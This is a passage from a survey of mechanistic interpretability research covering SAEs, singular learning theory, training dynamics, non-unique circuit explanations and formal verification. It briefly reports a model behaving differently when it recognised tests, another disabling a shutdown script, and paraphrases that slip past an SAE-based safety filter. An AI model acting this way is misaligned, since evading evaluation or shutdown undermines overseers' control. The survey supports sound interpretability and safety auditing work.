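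Counts of mechanistic interpretability papers depend heavily on the sources searched. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found only 23 publications from 2024 when they searched the Web of Science database for "mechanistic interpretability". They note that such searches miss forum posts and papers that never use the term. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers at three venues in 2025, 3.7 times as many as before. None of these studies compares the mathematical traditions.

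A better study would record the tool and the question in each paper, then check whether new questions tend to follow new tools. It could also measure how separate the traditions are. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) did this for AI safety and AI ethics research using a network of 6,442 papers, and found that a small number of researchers and papers provided most of the connections between the two fields. If topologists and SAE researchers are equally isolated from each other, a lack of contact might explain topology's limited use better than any weakness in the mathematics.

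### Linearity, safety and software

Linear methods may be popular because they work. The argument from the transformer's architecture suggests that networks really are close to linear. But a tool's output often cannot test the assumptions behind it. An SAE, for example, returns a list of directions whether the network represents a variable along a line or around a curve. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, lists assumptions that researchers seldom state. Users of SAEs assume that the learned dictionary recovers the network's own features rather than an arbitrary alternative, and users of probes assume that the relevant information is concentrated in a few neurons or a small subspace. Near-linearity can explain why linear tools succeed, but it does not explain well why there is a shortage of work on the cases where they fail.

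Safety goals may also explain the choice of problems. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that interpretability fell from 55.9% of AI safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while the combined share of robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% to 60%. The paper links this change to the spread of chat models, which people wanted to attack and protect. Shares can be unstable in years with few papers, but changes this large are hard to attribute to mathematics.

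Within interpretability, safety goals mostly determine which behaviours people study, but someone who wants to detect lying still has to decide what it might look like in the activations. Several papers in the *Shallow review*'s list of work on lie and deception detectors use probes, some of them explicitly linear. In these cases, linear algebra determined the form of the answer to a question chosen for safety reasons.

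Access to models and code also affects which problems researchers choose. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka list eleven milestones in the field between 2020 and 2023. For ten of them, they name the network studied, and each is either a small experimental network or a model with public weights, such as GPT-2. Outsiders could not have traced circuits in a commercial model without its weights, whatever mathematics they used.

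Software can also preserve earlier choices. *Mechanist* (2026) describes an AI system for interpretability research with a library of 32 methods in eleven families, including probing, dictionary learning and causal attribution. Each method comes with executable code and instructions. As AI systems run more of the experiments, they may rarely try methods missing from such a library. But having code available does not ensure that researchers will use a method. Free software for persistent homology has existed for more than a decade, and few researchers have used it on language models.

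Money and prestige probably influenced the choice of problems too. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that charities linked to effective altruism gave millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability, and that promising sparse autoencoder results from Anthropic prompted a flurry of further work. Sparse coding was already well known by then, so the mathematics alone cannot explain the timing of this work.

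These explanations leave a smaller but important role for mathematical tools. Goals, funding and access can lead researchers to study deception in a particular model, but the tools still affect how they phrase the question and what they count as progress. The clearest evidence comes from a team that changed its mind about sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In early December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Its leader, Neel Nanda, had already expressed doubts about that goal in a July interview with Rob Wiblin. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) proposes starting from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and using the simplest method that works.

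The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, hoping they would provide an interpretable description of any activation. It measured progress by how accurately an SAE reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity, and found designs that scored better. Looking back, the researchers could not say what the better scores meant. Perfect reconstruction was unrealistic, and nobody knew how much error was acceptable. They felt they had learned little about their original question in the first six months.

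This is close to what the argument predicts. Sparse coding provided two convenient measurements, and researchers worked on improving their scores on these instead of finding out whether SAEs explained anything. The account comes from one team and was written to justify a change of plan, but the researchers were criticising their own work and had little reason to exaggerate the mistake.

The team now recommends "proxy tasks", objective tests on current models that should indicate progress towards the real goal. For instance, they had expected probes built from a few SAE latents to work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but this proved mostly false. SAEs still seemed useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal, but the team concluded that this use did not justify the amount of work the field was putting into them.

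Their main example is an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had fallen to 0%, partly because it recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple vector. DeepMind's team also investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. Its written reasoning suggested confusion between two instructions. The team did not need to examine its activations, because the model always complied once they stated clearly that shutdown took priority.

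Proxy tasks with a clear connection to something people care about are a better guide than reconstruction error, but they still leave an incentive to study what is easy to measure. Nanda and colleagues suggest exploring an idea for a limited period, often about two weeks, and treating the lack of a suitable proxy task as a bad sign. A neglected question, which by definition lacks a measurement, is likely to look bad by this standard. Nanda and colleagues also call their own approach "neglected", but they mean only that too few people use it.

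One reader of the announcement objected that nobody could have predicted the practical effects of Newton's or Darwin's discoveries. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a related complaint, that researchers keep methods that beat simpler baselines whether or not those methods produce understanding. Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should pursue open-ended science, but disagree among themselves about how many. They expect curiosity to draw too many people to it, because researchers enjoy elegant problems. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the Sonnet 4.5 work, takes a middle course, exploring freely and using objective tasks mainly to check the result at the end.

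### Does interpretability need new mathematics?

The pragmatic team wants new methods mainly where simple ones have failed at a worthwhile task, but Sharkey and colleagues argue that current ways of splitting a network into parts lack solid theoretical foundations. An article in The Gradient predicts that geometric tools designed for deep learning will be more useful than tools designed for other fields, and cites the linear representation hypothesis as an early example of such work.

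New theory takes time to develop, and a proof about one kind of network may be of little use once engineers have moved on to another. Mathematicians also tend to extend a theory towards the questions it handles well, so purpose-built mathematics would still leave some questions neglected. Some proposals for new foundations also borrow from existing fields. The *Shallow review* lists several projects that apply renormalisation, a method physicists use to describe a system at different scales.

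Recent work suggests that old mathematics is still very useful when a problem is stated precisely enough. Garg and colleagues used theorems from 1941 and 2003 to prove a lower bound for linear decoding, but they could apply these theorems only after distinguishing between storing a feature and reading it.

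## Questions about training and about change over a text

Most of the methods described so far analyse the activations of a finished model, one vector at a time. A researcher can use them to find the weekday circle, but that circle could have formed because neighbouring days often occur together in the training text or because adding days required it, and the finished activations may look the same either way. The activation at the word "Friday" also doesn't show what happens to that information two thousand tokens later. How a mechanism forms and how a model's internal state changes over a long text both matter for predicting and monitoring AI systems, and both questions may be neglected.

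### How much room a solution has

A network's weights are a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Training moves this point to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the network predicts its training data. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which starts from the fact that many different weight settings can give exactly the same function. Developmental interpretability uses this theory to study how structure forms during training.

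Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted Watanabe's main quantity to the neighbourhood of a single trained network. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is less than ε above the trained network's. As ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m is a whole number. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). When it is low, the volume shrinks slowly, so there are many ways to vary the weights without raising the loss much.

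We can work out λ by hand for two losses in two weights, x and y. For x² + y², the settings with loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. The loss x²y² arises in a tiny network that multiplies its input by x and then by y, when the right output is always zero. Setting either weight to zero is enough, so the low-loss region is a cross along the two axes. Within the square where x and y run from −1 to 1, its area is

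4√ε · (1 + ½ log 1/ε)

so λ = 1/2, and the logarithm means that m = 2. When ε falls from 0.0001 to 0.000001, the disc becomes 100 times smaller, but the cross only about seven times smaller.

If the loss rises quadratically in all d directions, the LLC, λ, is d/2. A direction in which the loss rises only as the fourth power contributes 1/4 instead of 1/2, and a direction in which it stays constant contributes nothing. The LLC does not measure steepness, since x² + y² and 100x² + y² both have λ = 1.

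The theory uses λ to predict which solution a Bayesian learner will settle on after n examples. It should be the one with the lowest value of

nL + λ log n

where L is the solution's loss and smaller terms are left out. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and λ = 10, while a complex one has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 20. The simple solution wins until n is about 9,100, and then the learner switches to the complex one. This suggests why training might proceed in stages. Networks learn by gradient descent, however, and not by Bayesian updating. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, describe the correspondence between the two as a hypothesis with some support.

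Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly. Lau and colleagues instead start at the trained weights w* and take many small, noisy steps, with a pull back towards the start. They then estimate

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss along the way − loss at w*)

where β controls how strongly the steps favour low loss. The estimates were accurate in deep linear networks, for which the true values are known.

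### Stages in a small transformer

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC throughout the training of a language model with two attention layers, no MLPs and about three million parameters. They divided training into periods at the plateaus in the estimate, then checked what the model learned in each.

| Training steps | What changed |
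|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common phrases and began to use token positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token began to form |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the model began to learn from its context |
| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

During the second period, the heads that would later form the induction circuit had begun to read from and write to a shared part of the residual stream, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs showed any sign of the circuit. Other training runs divided into similar periods.

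With this approach, researchers can notice that something has changed without understanding the mechanism. Nanda's group could track how a network learned modular addition only after working out its algorithm. But earlier research had already identified most of the changes that Hoogland and colleagues checked for, so their study is better evidence that the LLC detects known changes than that it can reveal new ones. The LLC is also defined only at a minimum of the loss, which a network in the middle of training has not reached.

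The example of the Bayesian learner explains only rises in the LLC, but the LLC fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500. A second transformer, trained on linear regression problems, suggests a possible cause. Late in its training, many weights in its final normalisation went to zero, which made the output insensitive to other weights. Hoogland and colleagues think this partly explains the large fall in that model's LLC, but they consider a full theory of such falls an open problem.

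### Changing the data to change the mechanism

A plateau in the LLC doesn't show which training examples produced a mechanism. Wang and Murfet address this with susceptibilities, which measure how some property φ of the network would respond if one training example z counted for slightly more:

χ_z(φ) = −Cov(φ, ℓ_z − L)

Here ℓ_z is the loss on that example, and the covariance is taken over weight settings sampled near the trained ones. If φ tends to be low when the loss on z is low, giving z more weight in the data should lower φ. If a matrix χ holds the susceptibilities for many properties and examples, a small reweighting dh of the data changes the properties by dμ = χ dh. Applying the pseudoinverse of χ to a desired change dμ gives the smallest reweighting that produces it. Wang and Murfet call this "patterning".

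They used it on the same small transformer that Hoogland and colleagues had studied. One pattern in the susceptibilities linked the induction circuit to tokens that repeat an earlier sequence. When they retrained the model with those tokens' weight set to zero, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. When they gave those tokens four times the normal weight, the heads formed sooner, and the models often had three instead of one or two. Because these experiments changed the training, they are much stronger evidence about the circuit's origin than a correlation between two curves.

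Their other experiment used networks that classify strings of brackets as correctly nested or not. The training data omitted strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not nested. A network could classify every training example correctly either by checking the nesting or by comparing the numbers of opening and closing brackets. The omitted strings show which rule it learned, since a network that only counts will wrongly accept them. Among 100 networks trained on the original data, average accuracy on these strings was 31%.

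Wang and Murfet then added strings that were nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. As they had predicted, this raised the LLC of the nesting solution and made counting more likely. All 100 new networks learned to count, with an average accuracy of 0.4%. Strings chosen to favor nesting by raising the LLC of the counting solution increased accuracy to 50%, but they instead lowered the LLC of both solutions, and that of nesting more.

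*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) used susceptibilities to study the small language model Pythia-14M after training. It grouped tokens that affect the model in similar ways and found 510 interpretable clusters, of which 50.8% matched sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. The overlap is encouraging because susceptibilities are computed by varying the weights, while SAEs are trained on activations. However, both methods could be picking up the same regularities in the text, whether or not the model uses them.

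In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied patterning to a much larger model, a reward model with nine billion parameters. Developers use reward models to score a chatbot's answers during training, and these models often favour long or heavily formatted answers. After patterning, accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on comparisons where the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. It fell by 14.0 points where the right answer had the more elaborate style, and by 1.5 points where the styles matched. The model therefore relied less on style but was no better at judging content. A version with more detailed targets did slightly better overall, with a gain of 10.2 points and a loss of 5.6.

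The same weights on the data also worked for smaller and larger models in the same family, which suggests that they capture something about the data. But the targeted properties were benchmark losses, so the study shows how training data affect behaviour without identifying the mechanism that changed.

### A test against a known circuit

If the geometry of the loss reflects mechanisms, the parts of a network that matter most to a task should have the most tightly constrained weights. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested this in Pythia-1B, which has 154 public training checkpoints. They used interventions to identify a circuit of 26 heads and MLPs that helps the model close brackets, then measured the loss geometry of all 144 heads and MLPs at every checkpoint.

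One of their measures was how steeply, on average, predictions change as a component's weights move. From one checkpoint to the next, changes in steepness had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of removing the component. But the correlation was still 0.50 when they replaced each component's own removal effect with the median across the whole model, so most of the agreement came from a trend that all the components shared.

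A count of constrained directions, which is closer to the LLC, was more specific to each component. Changes in the count had a correlation of 0.40 with the component's own removal effect and 0.13 with the median effect. For the 26 circuit components, however, the correlation with their own removal effects was only 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that these components became more important by acting more strongly along directions that were already constrained, which leaves the count unchanged. The count is therefore a poor way to detect that an existing circuit is growing stronger.

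The study also casts doubt on the usual estimates of the LLC in large models. With standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it no longer measured the neighbourhood of the trained network. When Ji and colleagues held the weights close enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected only the distribution the method assumes at the start. *From Global to Local* (2025) had argued that the sampler's convergence guarantees rest on assumptions that probably fail for neural networks. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) adds that the estimates vary with β, although in theory they should not.

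Murfet co-wrote the studies by Lau's and Hoogland's groups and both papers on patterning, so an outside test is especially valuable. Ji and colleagues studied one model and one artificial task. On ordinary text containing brackets, the correlation between the components' LLC estimates and the effects of removing them fell from 0.64 to 0.16 at the final checkpoint, though the circuit had not been identified on such text.

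### Learning mechanics

The LLC describes the space around a solution but not the path training takes to reach it. For the loss x²y², gradient descent with very small steps changes x at a rate of −2xy² and y at a rate of −2x²y. The difference x² − y² stays constant because its rate of change is −4x²y² + 4x²y² = 0. Training that starts at (1, 0.5) therefore ends at (0.87, 0), while training that starts at (0.5, 1) ends at (0, 0.87), so a different weight goes to zero in each case. Both solutions have the same LLC, λ = 1/2, but the conserved quantity x² − y² determines which one training reaches.

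In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) cite a version of this conservation law for deep linear networks as one sign that a "learning mechanics" is emerging. They use the term for a mathematical theory of training that makes testable predictions about overall quantities, as physics does for gases and fluids. Their other evidence includes simple laws for how performance improves with scale, and rules for choosing a large model's learning rate by experimenting on a small one.

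They compare learning mechanics to physics and interpretability to biology. They suggest that learning mechanics could show interpretability researchers when common assumptions hold, such as that features are linear and sparse or that circuits occupy a small part of the network. It could also explain why particular mechanisms form. They regard developmental interpretability as pursuing the same goal with different tools.

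So far this is mostly a research programme. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that a first-principles account of large language models will take a long time. The two main kinds of network that theorists can solve exactly are both limited, since deep linear networks can learn only linear functions and kernel methods keep their features fixed. Deriving the conserved quantity for two weights takes a few lines, but nobody has a comparable derivation for the induction circuit in a commercial model.

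### How neglected is training?

The question of how mechanisms form no longer meets the definition of neglect. In the *Shallow review*'s estimates for 2025, learning dynamics had about as many researchers as representation geometry. The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues has a chapter on learning dynamics and another on tracing behaviour back to training data. Resolution, a new nonprofit that brings together researchers from the singular learning theory group Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Singular learning theory is only one of its areas, but any remaining gaps are clearly not due to a lack of interest.

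Data are a more serious constraint. Ji and colleagues needed 154 checkpoints, while most developers release only a model's final weights, if they release any. Patterning also requires the training data and enough computing power to retrain the model. Better access would not solve the measurement problem, though, because researchers still lack the mathematics to estimate the LLC reliably in a large model, even though the quantity itself is mathematically defined.

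### States that settle and states that grow

For change over a sequence, researchers had suitable mathematics long before transformers. A recurrent network, like the one Elman studied in 1991, updates a state of fixed size at every step:

h_{t+1} = F(h_t, x_t)

where x_t is the current input. This makes it a dynamical system, and a standard way to study such a system is to hold the input constant and look for fixed points, where F(h, x) = h. Near a fixed point, a small displacement δ becomes approximately Jδ after one step, where J is the matrix of derivatives of F. Directions in which J shrinks displacements are stable, and directions in which it stretches them are unstable.

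A single unit with the rule h_{t+1} = tanh(2h_t) has fixed points at 0 and about ±0.96. Each step doubles a small displacement from 0 but shrinks a small displacement from either outer point to about a sixth of its size. The unit therefore settles at one of the outer points, which lets it store one bit. To change the bit, an input has to push the state past 0.

In 2013, David Sussillo and Omri Barak showed how to find fixed points in trained networks with many units. They searched for states that minimise the speed ½‖F(h, x) − h‖², which also finds regions where the state changes slowly without stopping. In a network trained to remember three bits, they found eight stable points, one for each combination of bits, with unstable points between them that govern how the network switches from one memory to another. Researchers can use this method to explain why a network keeps a piece of information,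 whereas Elman's graphs could show only that it did.

Fixed-point analysis does not transfer directly to transformers, because a transformer's state grows with each token and so can't return to the same point. The state includes the keys and values of every earlier token, which the attention heads can read. In GPT-3, which has 96 layers and a 12,288-dimensional residual stream, the keys and values come to about 2.4 million numbers per token, or 4.7 billion after 2,000 tokens.

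Researchers can still follow a particular variable through a text. The studies of line breaks and target lengths did this for counts, and the work on belief states also predicts how the state should change after every token. But in each case the researchers knew or guessed which variable to follow.

### Features that last for many tokens

SAEs were supposed to find variables without such guesses, but the standard training loss treats every activation separately, so shuffling the tokens' activations would not change the loss for any given dictionary. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that this amounts to assuming that concepts are uncorrelated from one token to the next and that every token takes the same number of concepts to explain. Both assumptions are badly wrong for language, because a French document usually stays French and some words introduce much more new information than others.

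An SAE can still use information from earlier tokens, because the transformer has already included it in the current activation. But the SAE's training doesn't encourage it to represent a lasting property in the same way throughout a text. *Priors in Time* argues that this can contribute to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one feature among several narrower latents.

The assumption also makes descriptions longer than they need to be. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, identifying the one for French takes 12 bits. Doing so at each of 1,000 tokens takes 12,000 bits, while identifying it once and recording where it starts and stops takes about 32. A time-aware method could add a training reward for keeping some latents active across neighbouring tokens. It could also split each activation into a part that earlier activations predict and a remainder that is new, and look for features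 in each part separately. But a method designed to find lasting features may make features look more stable than they are, so it needs the same causal tests as an ordinary SAE.

### Long reasoning traces

Many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. The architecture makes this text part of the computation. At any position, layer 50 can use the outputs of lower layers at earlier positions, but not the outputs of layer 60. The results of the last layers can reach the early layers only through the tokens the model outputs, so a calculation with more successive steps than the model has layers must pass through the text.

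Researchers can intervene on the text instead of the activations. In 2025, Bogdan and colleagues resampled reasoning traces many times from a chosen sentence onwards. They compared the final answers from traces that kept the sentence with those from traces where the model wrote one with a different meaning. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step tended to have the most effect. This causal test works on traces about any subject, but it doesn't show what the model stored internally when it wrote or read the sentence.

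It is harder to judge whether change over a text is neglected. Barez and colleagues' survey has no heading for it, but researchers often study it under other names, such as induction heads, counting or chain-of-thought reasoning. Over short stretches of text, they have done too much of this work for the question to count as neglected. The narrower question of how a model's internal state develops over thousands of tokens comes closer to the definition, because researchers have no agreed way to measure it with the common tools. Work on reasoning traces, however, shows they are interested in it.

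Researchers lack suitable mathematics more than they lack data, since anyone who can run an open model can record its activations at every token. Elman could follow a network with 70 hidden units by plotting a few principal components of its state. For a transformer, researchers would need to reduce billions of stored numbers to a summary that is small enough to follow and still predicts what the model will do next.

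## Questions about completeness, uniqueness and guarantees

An auditor can show that a language model has a hidden goal by finding a single convincing mechanism for it, but showing that the model has none is much harder. The auditor's explanation has to cover everything the model does, because the goal might be in the part left out. It has to be the only explanation that fits, because an equally good one might include the goal. It also has to hold on inputs that nobody has tried, because a model may act on a hidden goal only rarely.

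Most of the measurements described so far are averages over a sample of inputs, and averages are poorly suited to all three requirements. Suppose an SAE reconstructs activations perfectly except on one input in a million, where its error raises the model's loss by 20 bits per token. The average loss rises by only 0.00002 bits per token, which nobody would notice, but that input could be the one on which the model pursues its hidden goal.

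### What sparse autoencoders leave out

An SAE's reconstruction of an activation x nearly always leaves a remainder:

e(x) = x − SAE(x)

Researchers measure how much the remainder matters by running the model on the reconstructions instead of the real activations. Sharkey and colleagues report that when Gao's group did this with a 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. Circuit researchers sometimes add the remainder back as an "error node". This restores the model's behaviour, but the error node contains everything the SAE failed to explain, which may include what the auditor is looking for.

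The remainder seems to contain more than rare features that a larger SAE would find, which makes it more worrying. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examined it in SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. A linear map from x could predict between 15% and 72% of the variance in e(x), depending on the SAE, which suggests that SAEs miss whole subspaces of the activation. Larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

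Engels and colleagues call the part of an SAE's error that no linear map predicts "nonlinear error". In the middle layers they studied most closely, larger SAEs had less linear error but about the same amount of nonlinear error. If that trend continues, making SAEs larger will never be enough to remove it. Adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the part's size, so nonlinear error also affects the model. A better method of choosing the active latents hardly reduced nonlinear error, so the SAE's encoder is probably not the main cause. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, only slightly more than the 54% left by one trained on the linear part. Nobody yet knows what the nonlinear error contains.

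A good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data with 3,200 known features. Three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of them found only three. The fourth found 99.9% of the features, but only 43% when some were more common than others. A real model has no list of true features, so an auditor could measure the variance explained but not the share of true features found.

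The latents an SAE finds also depend on the text used to train it. Sharkey and colleagues describe work by Kissane's group on models that refuse harmful requests, in which SAEs trained on chat conversations had a good latent for refusal but SAEs trained on ordinary web-style text generally did not. An auditor using an SAE trained on web-style text could look for refusal, find nothing, and wrongly conclude that the model has no such concept.

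### 45,702 explanations of one small network

Even an explanation that leaves nothing out may have rivals. For example, a network might compute the exclusive or (XOR) of two bits x and y as

(x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y)

or as

(x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT x)

The first version has a step that checks whether both bits are 1, and the second doesn't. If both versions pass every test, we cannot claim that the network never makes this check. We would have the same problem if the step checked whether anyone was monitoring the model.

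Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to list all its circuits, and 85 of these computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 ways to label every neuron with a logic gate that fitted its activations.

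They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for parts of the network that matched either one perfectly under the swaps used in causal abstraction. They found 159 matches, some for each algorithm. In total they had 45,702 explanations, most of them incompatible with each other.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

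It is unusually easy to find many explanations that fit XOR, because there are only four possible inputs on which to test them. A language task allows many more tests. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a network that recognises handwritten digits, but those layers were also tiny. Better evidence that the problem affects language models comes from GPT-2, where a simpler circuit for choosing between two names matched the model at least as well as the full one.

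Sun and Toneva avoid having to choose an explanation. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To compare two models, they check whether each model's activations are more similar to those of a variant with the same circuit or to those of the other model. After n rounds with one comparison for each model, the score is

1 − |s/n − 1|

where s counts the comparisons in which a model's own variant was closer. If the models use the same algorithm, each comparison is like a coin toss, so s is about n and the score is near 1. If a model's own variant always wins, s is 2n and the score is 0.

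The researchers tested the score on transformers they built by hand to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their six algorithms sorted the list, and two counted duplicates. Pairs of sorting models scored 0.43 on average, but pairs of one sorting model and one counting model averaged only 0.01. The score could therefore let researchers study a small model and apply the results to a larger one that works the same way.

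An auditor might also compare a suspect model with a trusted one. But the resulting score covers only the task the inputs came from, so a hidden goal that affects the model's behavior only in other situations wouldn't lower it.

### Paraphrases that change the features

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider a safety system that blocks dangerous requests by reading a model's SAE features. In one example, the request is "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online." At the word "culture", four of the eight strongest features in Gemma 2 2B concern biology. Ladner and Althoff searched the activations around this request and a harmlessly changed version, such as one with "somebody" in place of "someone". They found a point where all four biology features had dropped out of the top eight, so a system that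 relied on them might let the request through.

They ran similar searches with sentences from Wikipedia on SAEs and transcoders for five open models. In the mildest paraphrases, one word was replaced by a synonym. The next level replaced every content word before the word of interest, and the strongest had a language model rewrite the sentence. They measured how much the top 20 features overlapped before and after, dividing the number of features on both lists by the number on either. Two lists with two features in common score 2/38, or about 0.05. These are some of the results for the layer with the least overlap:

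| Model and method | One synonym | All synonyms | Full rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SAE | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, SAE | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations of its paraphrases, noted the lowest and highest value of each coordinate, and searched the box between those limits for the point with the least overlap. The figures come from these points, not from the paraphrases themselves. GPT-2's activations have 768 coordinates, so two sentences that differ in all of them are at opposite corners of a box with 2⁷⁶⁸ corners. Most points in that box probably don't correspond to any sentence. Actual paraphrases may therefore change the features much less than the table suggests.

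A search can find bad cases but can't rule out worse ones, so Ladner and Althoff also used formal verification, which proves a statement about every point in the box. They calculated the lowest and highest reading each feature could have. A feature is certain to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others could reach its lowest reading. For the GPT-2 SAE at layer 6, they could prove this for only two or three of the original 20. The test can miss features that always stay in the top 20, because one feature's lowest reading and another's highest may occur at different points.

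An SAE that always activated the same 20 features would get a perfect stability score of 1, even if it reconstructed the activations poorly. Ladner and Althoff therefore also proved limits on the SAE's reconstruction error throughout the box. In GPT-2's layer 1, no coordinate was off by more than about 1 in a typical case, which is about as much as the model's own activations can vary within the box. The proven limits were larger in later layers. The errors found by searching also grew, so loose proofs don't fully explain the increase.

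Retraining the SAE to keep errors small throughout the box reduced the proven limit by about 90%. It also reduced the average number of active features from 74 to 14, but made the SAE somewhat less accurate on the original sentences. The top 20 features remained nearly as unstable as before.

Ladner and Althoff think GPT-2 itself may be the reason for the low feature overlap. GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction on 21% of the mildest paraphrases, and a faithful SAE should show different features for sentences that the model treats differently. Even so, an auditor who reads features from one wording may learn little about another.

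These proofs cover one layer at a time. To extend them to a whole model, researchers would have to show that every possible output of one layer fits inside the box of inputs assumed for the next. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the box is still about five times too small. Ladner and Althoff add that even a faithful SAE might have too few features to represent an unsafe feature, so proving it faithful would not rule out a hidden goal.

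Hadad and colleagues apply verification to circuits in image models. They join the full network and the circuit into one network with a shared input, then use a verifier to prove that the two outputs stay within a chosen tolerance of each other for every image close to the test images. They can also prove that the circuit keeps working when the parts it leaves out take any value in a given range. Circuits found by sampling had no such guarantee, and tiny changes to the input could make them disagree with the network.

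A statistical guarantee is easier to obtain for a large model. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, proved upper limits on the average loss of GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B by running each model on SAE reconstructions. Each limit is the sum of the loss measured this way, the change in loss that the SAE causes, a penalty for features missing from an earlier sample, and a margin for sampling error. They count a limit as informative if it is below the loss from guessing every token with equal probability, which is about 15.6 bits per token for GPT-2. This is a very low standard, and a limit on average loss guarantees almost nothing about rare inputs.

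### Using an explanation to prove a model's accuracy

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested explanations by using them in proofs. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower number, and copies the numbers it attends to.

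There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million, so trying them all can prove a model's exact accuracy. This requires no understanding of the model but a lot of computation. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the model is right when each smaller number is tested separately against the largest, it is also right when they appear together, so the proof only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. An even shorter proof groups all the numbers well below the largest and assumes that each does as much harm as the worst of them.

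| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| At most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Small numbers grouped | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Small numbers grouped, simpler bounds | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ in how they handle sums such as f(a, b) + g(b, c). The simpler method minimizes each part separately, so b can have a different value in each. If g depends mainly on b, we can move g's average over c into the first part, which puts most of the effect of b in one place. This doubled the accuracy that Gross and colleagues could prove, with about the same amount of computation.

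Shorter proofs generally guaranteed lower accuracy, but the quality of the explanation mattered too. Some proofs treated the head's attention scores as a matrix of rank one. Among those of similar length, the guaranteed accuracy was higher for models whose scores were closer to rank one. The guaranteed accuracy can therefore be used to measure the quality of the explanation over every input instead of a sample.

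The main obstacle was the accumulation of small errors. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, each error was small. But to prove a bound, they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way, which gave a total orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so they could prove nothing useful. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why errors in a network don't build up. One possible solution is to estimate typical behaviour instead of proving the worst case, but this gives up part of the guarantee.

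A proof of 95.3% accuracy would still leave an auditor with almost 790,000 inputs on which the model could give any output. Someone also has to state formally what to prove. That is easy for "outputs the largest number", but nobody has a comparable definition of "has no hidden goal".

### How good does an explanation need to be?

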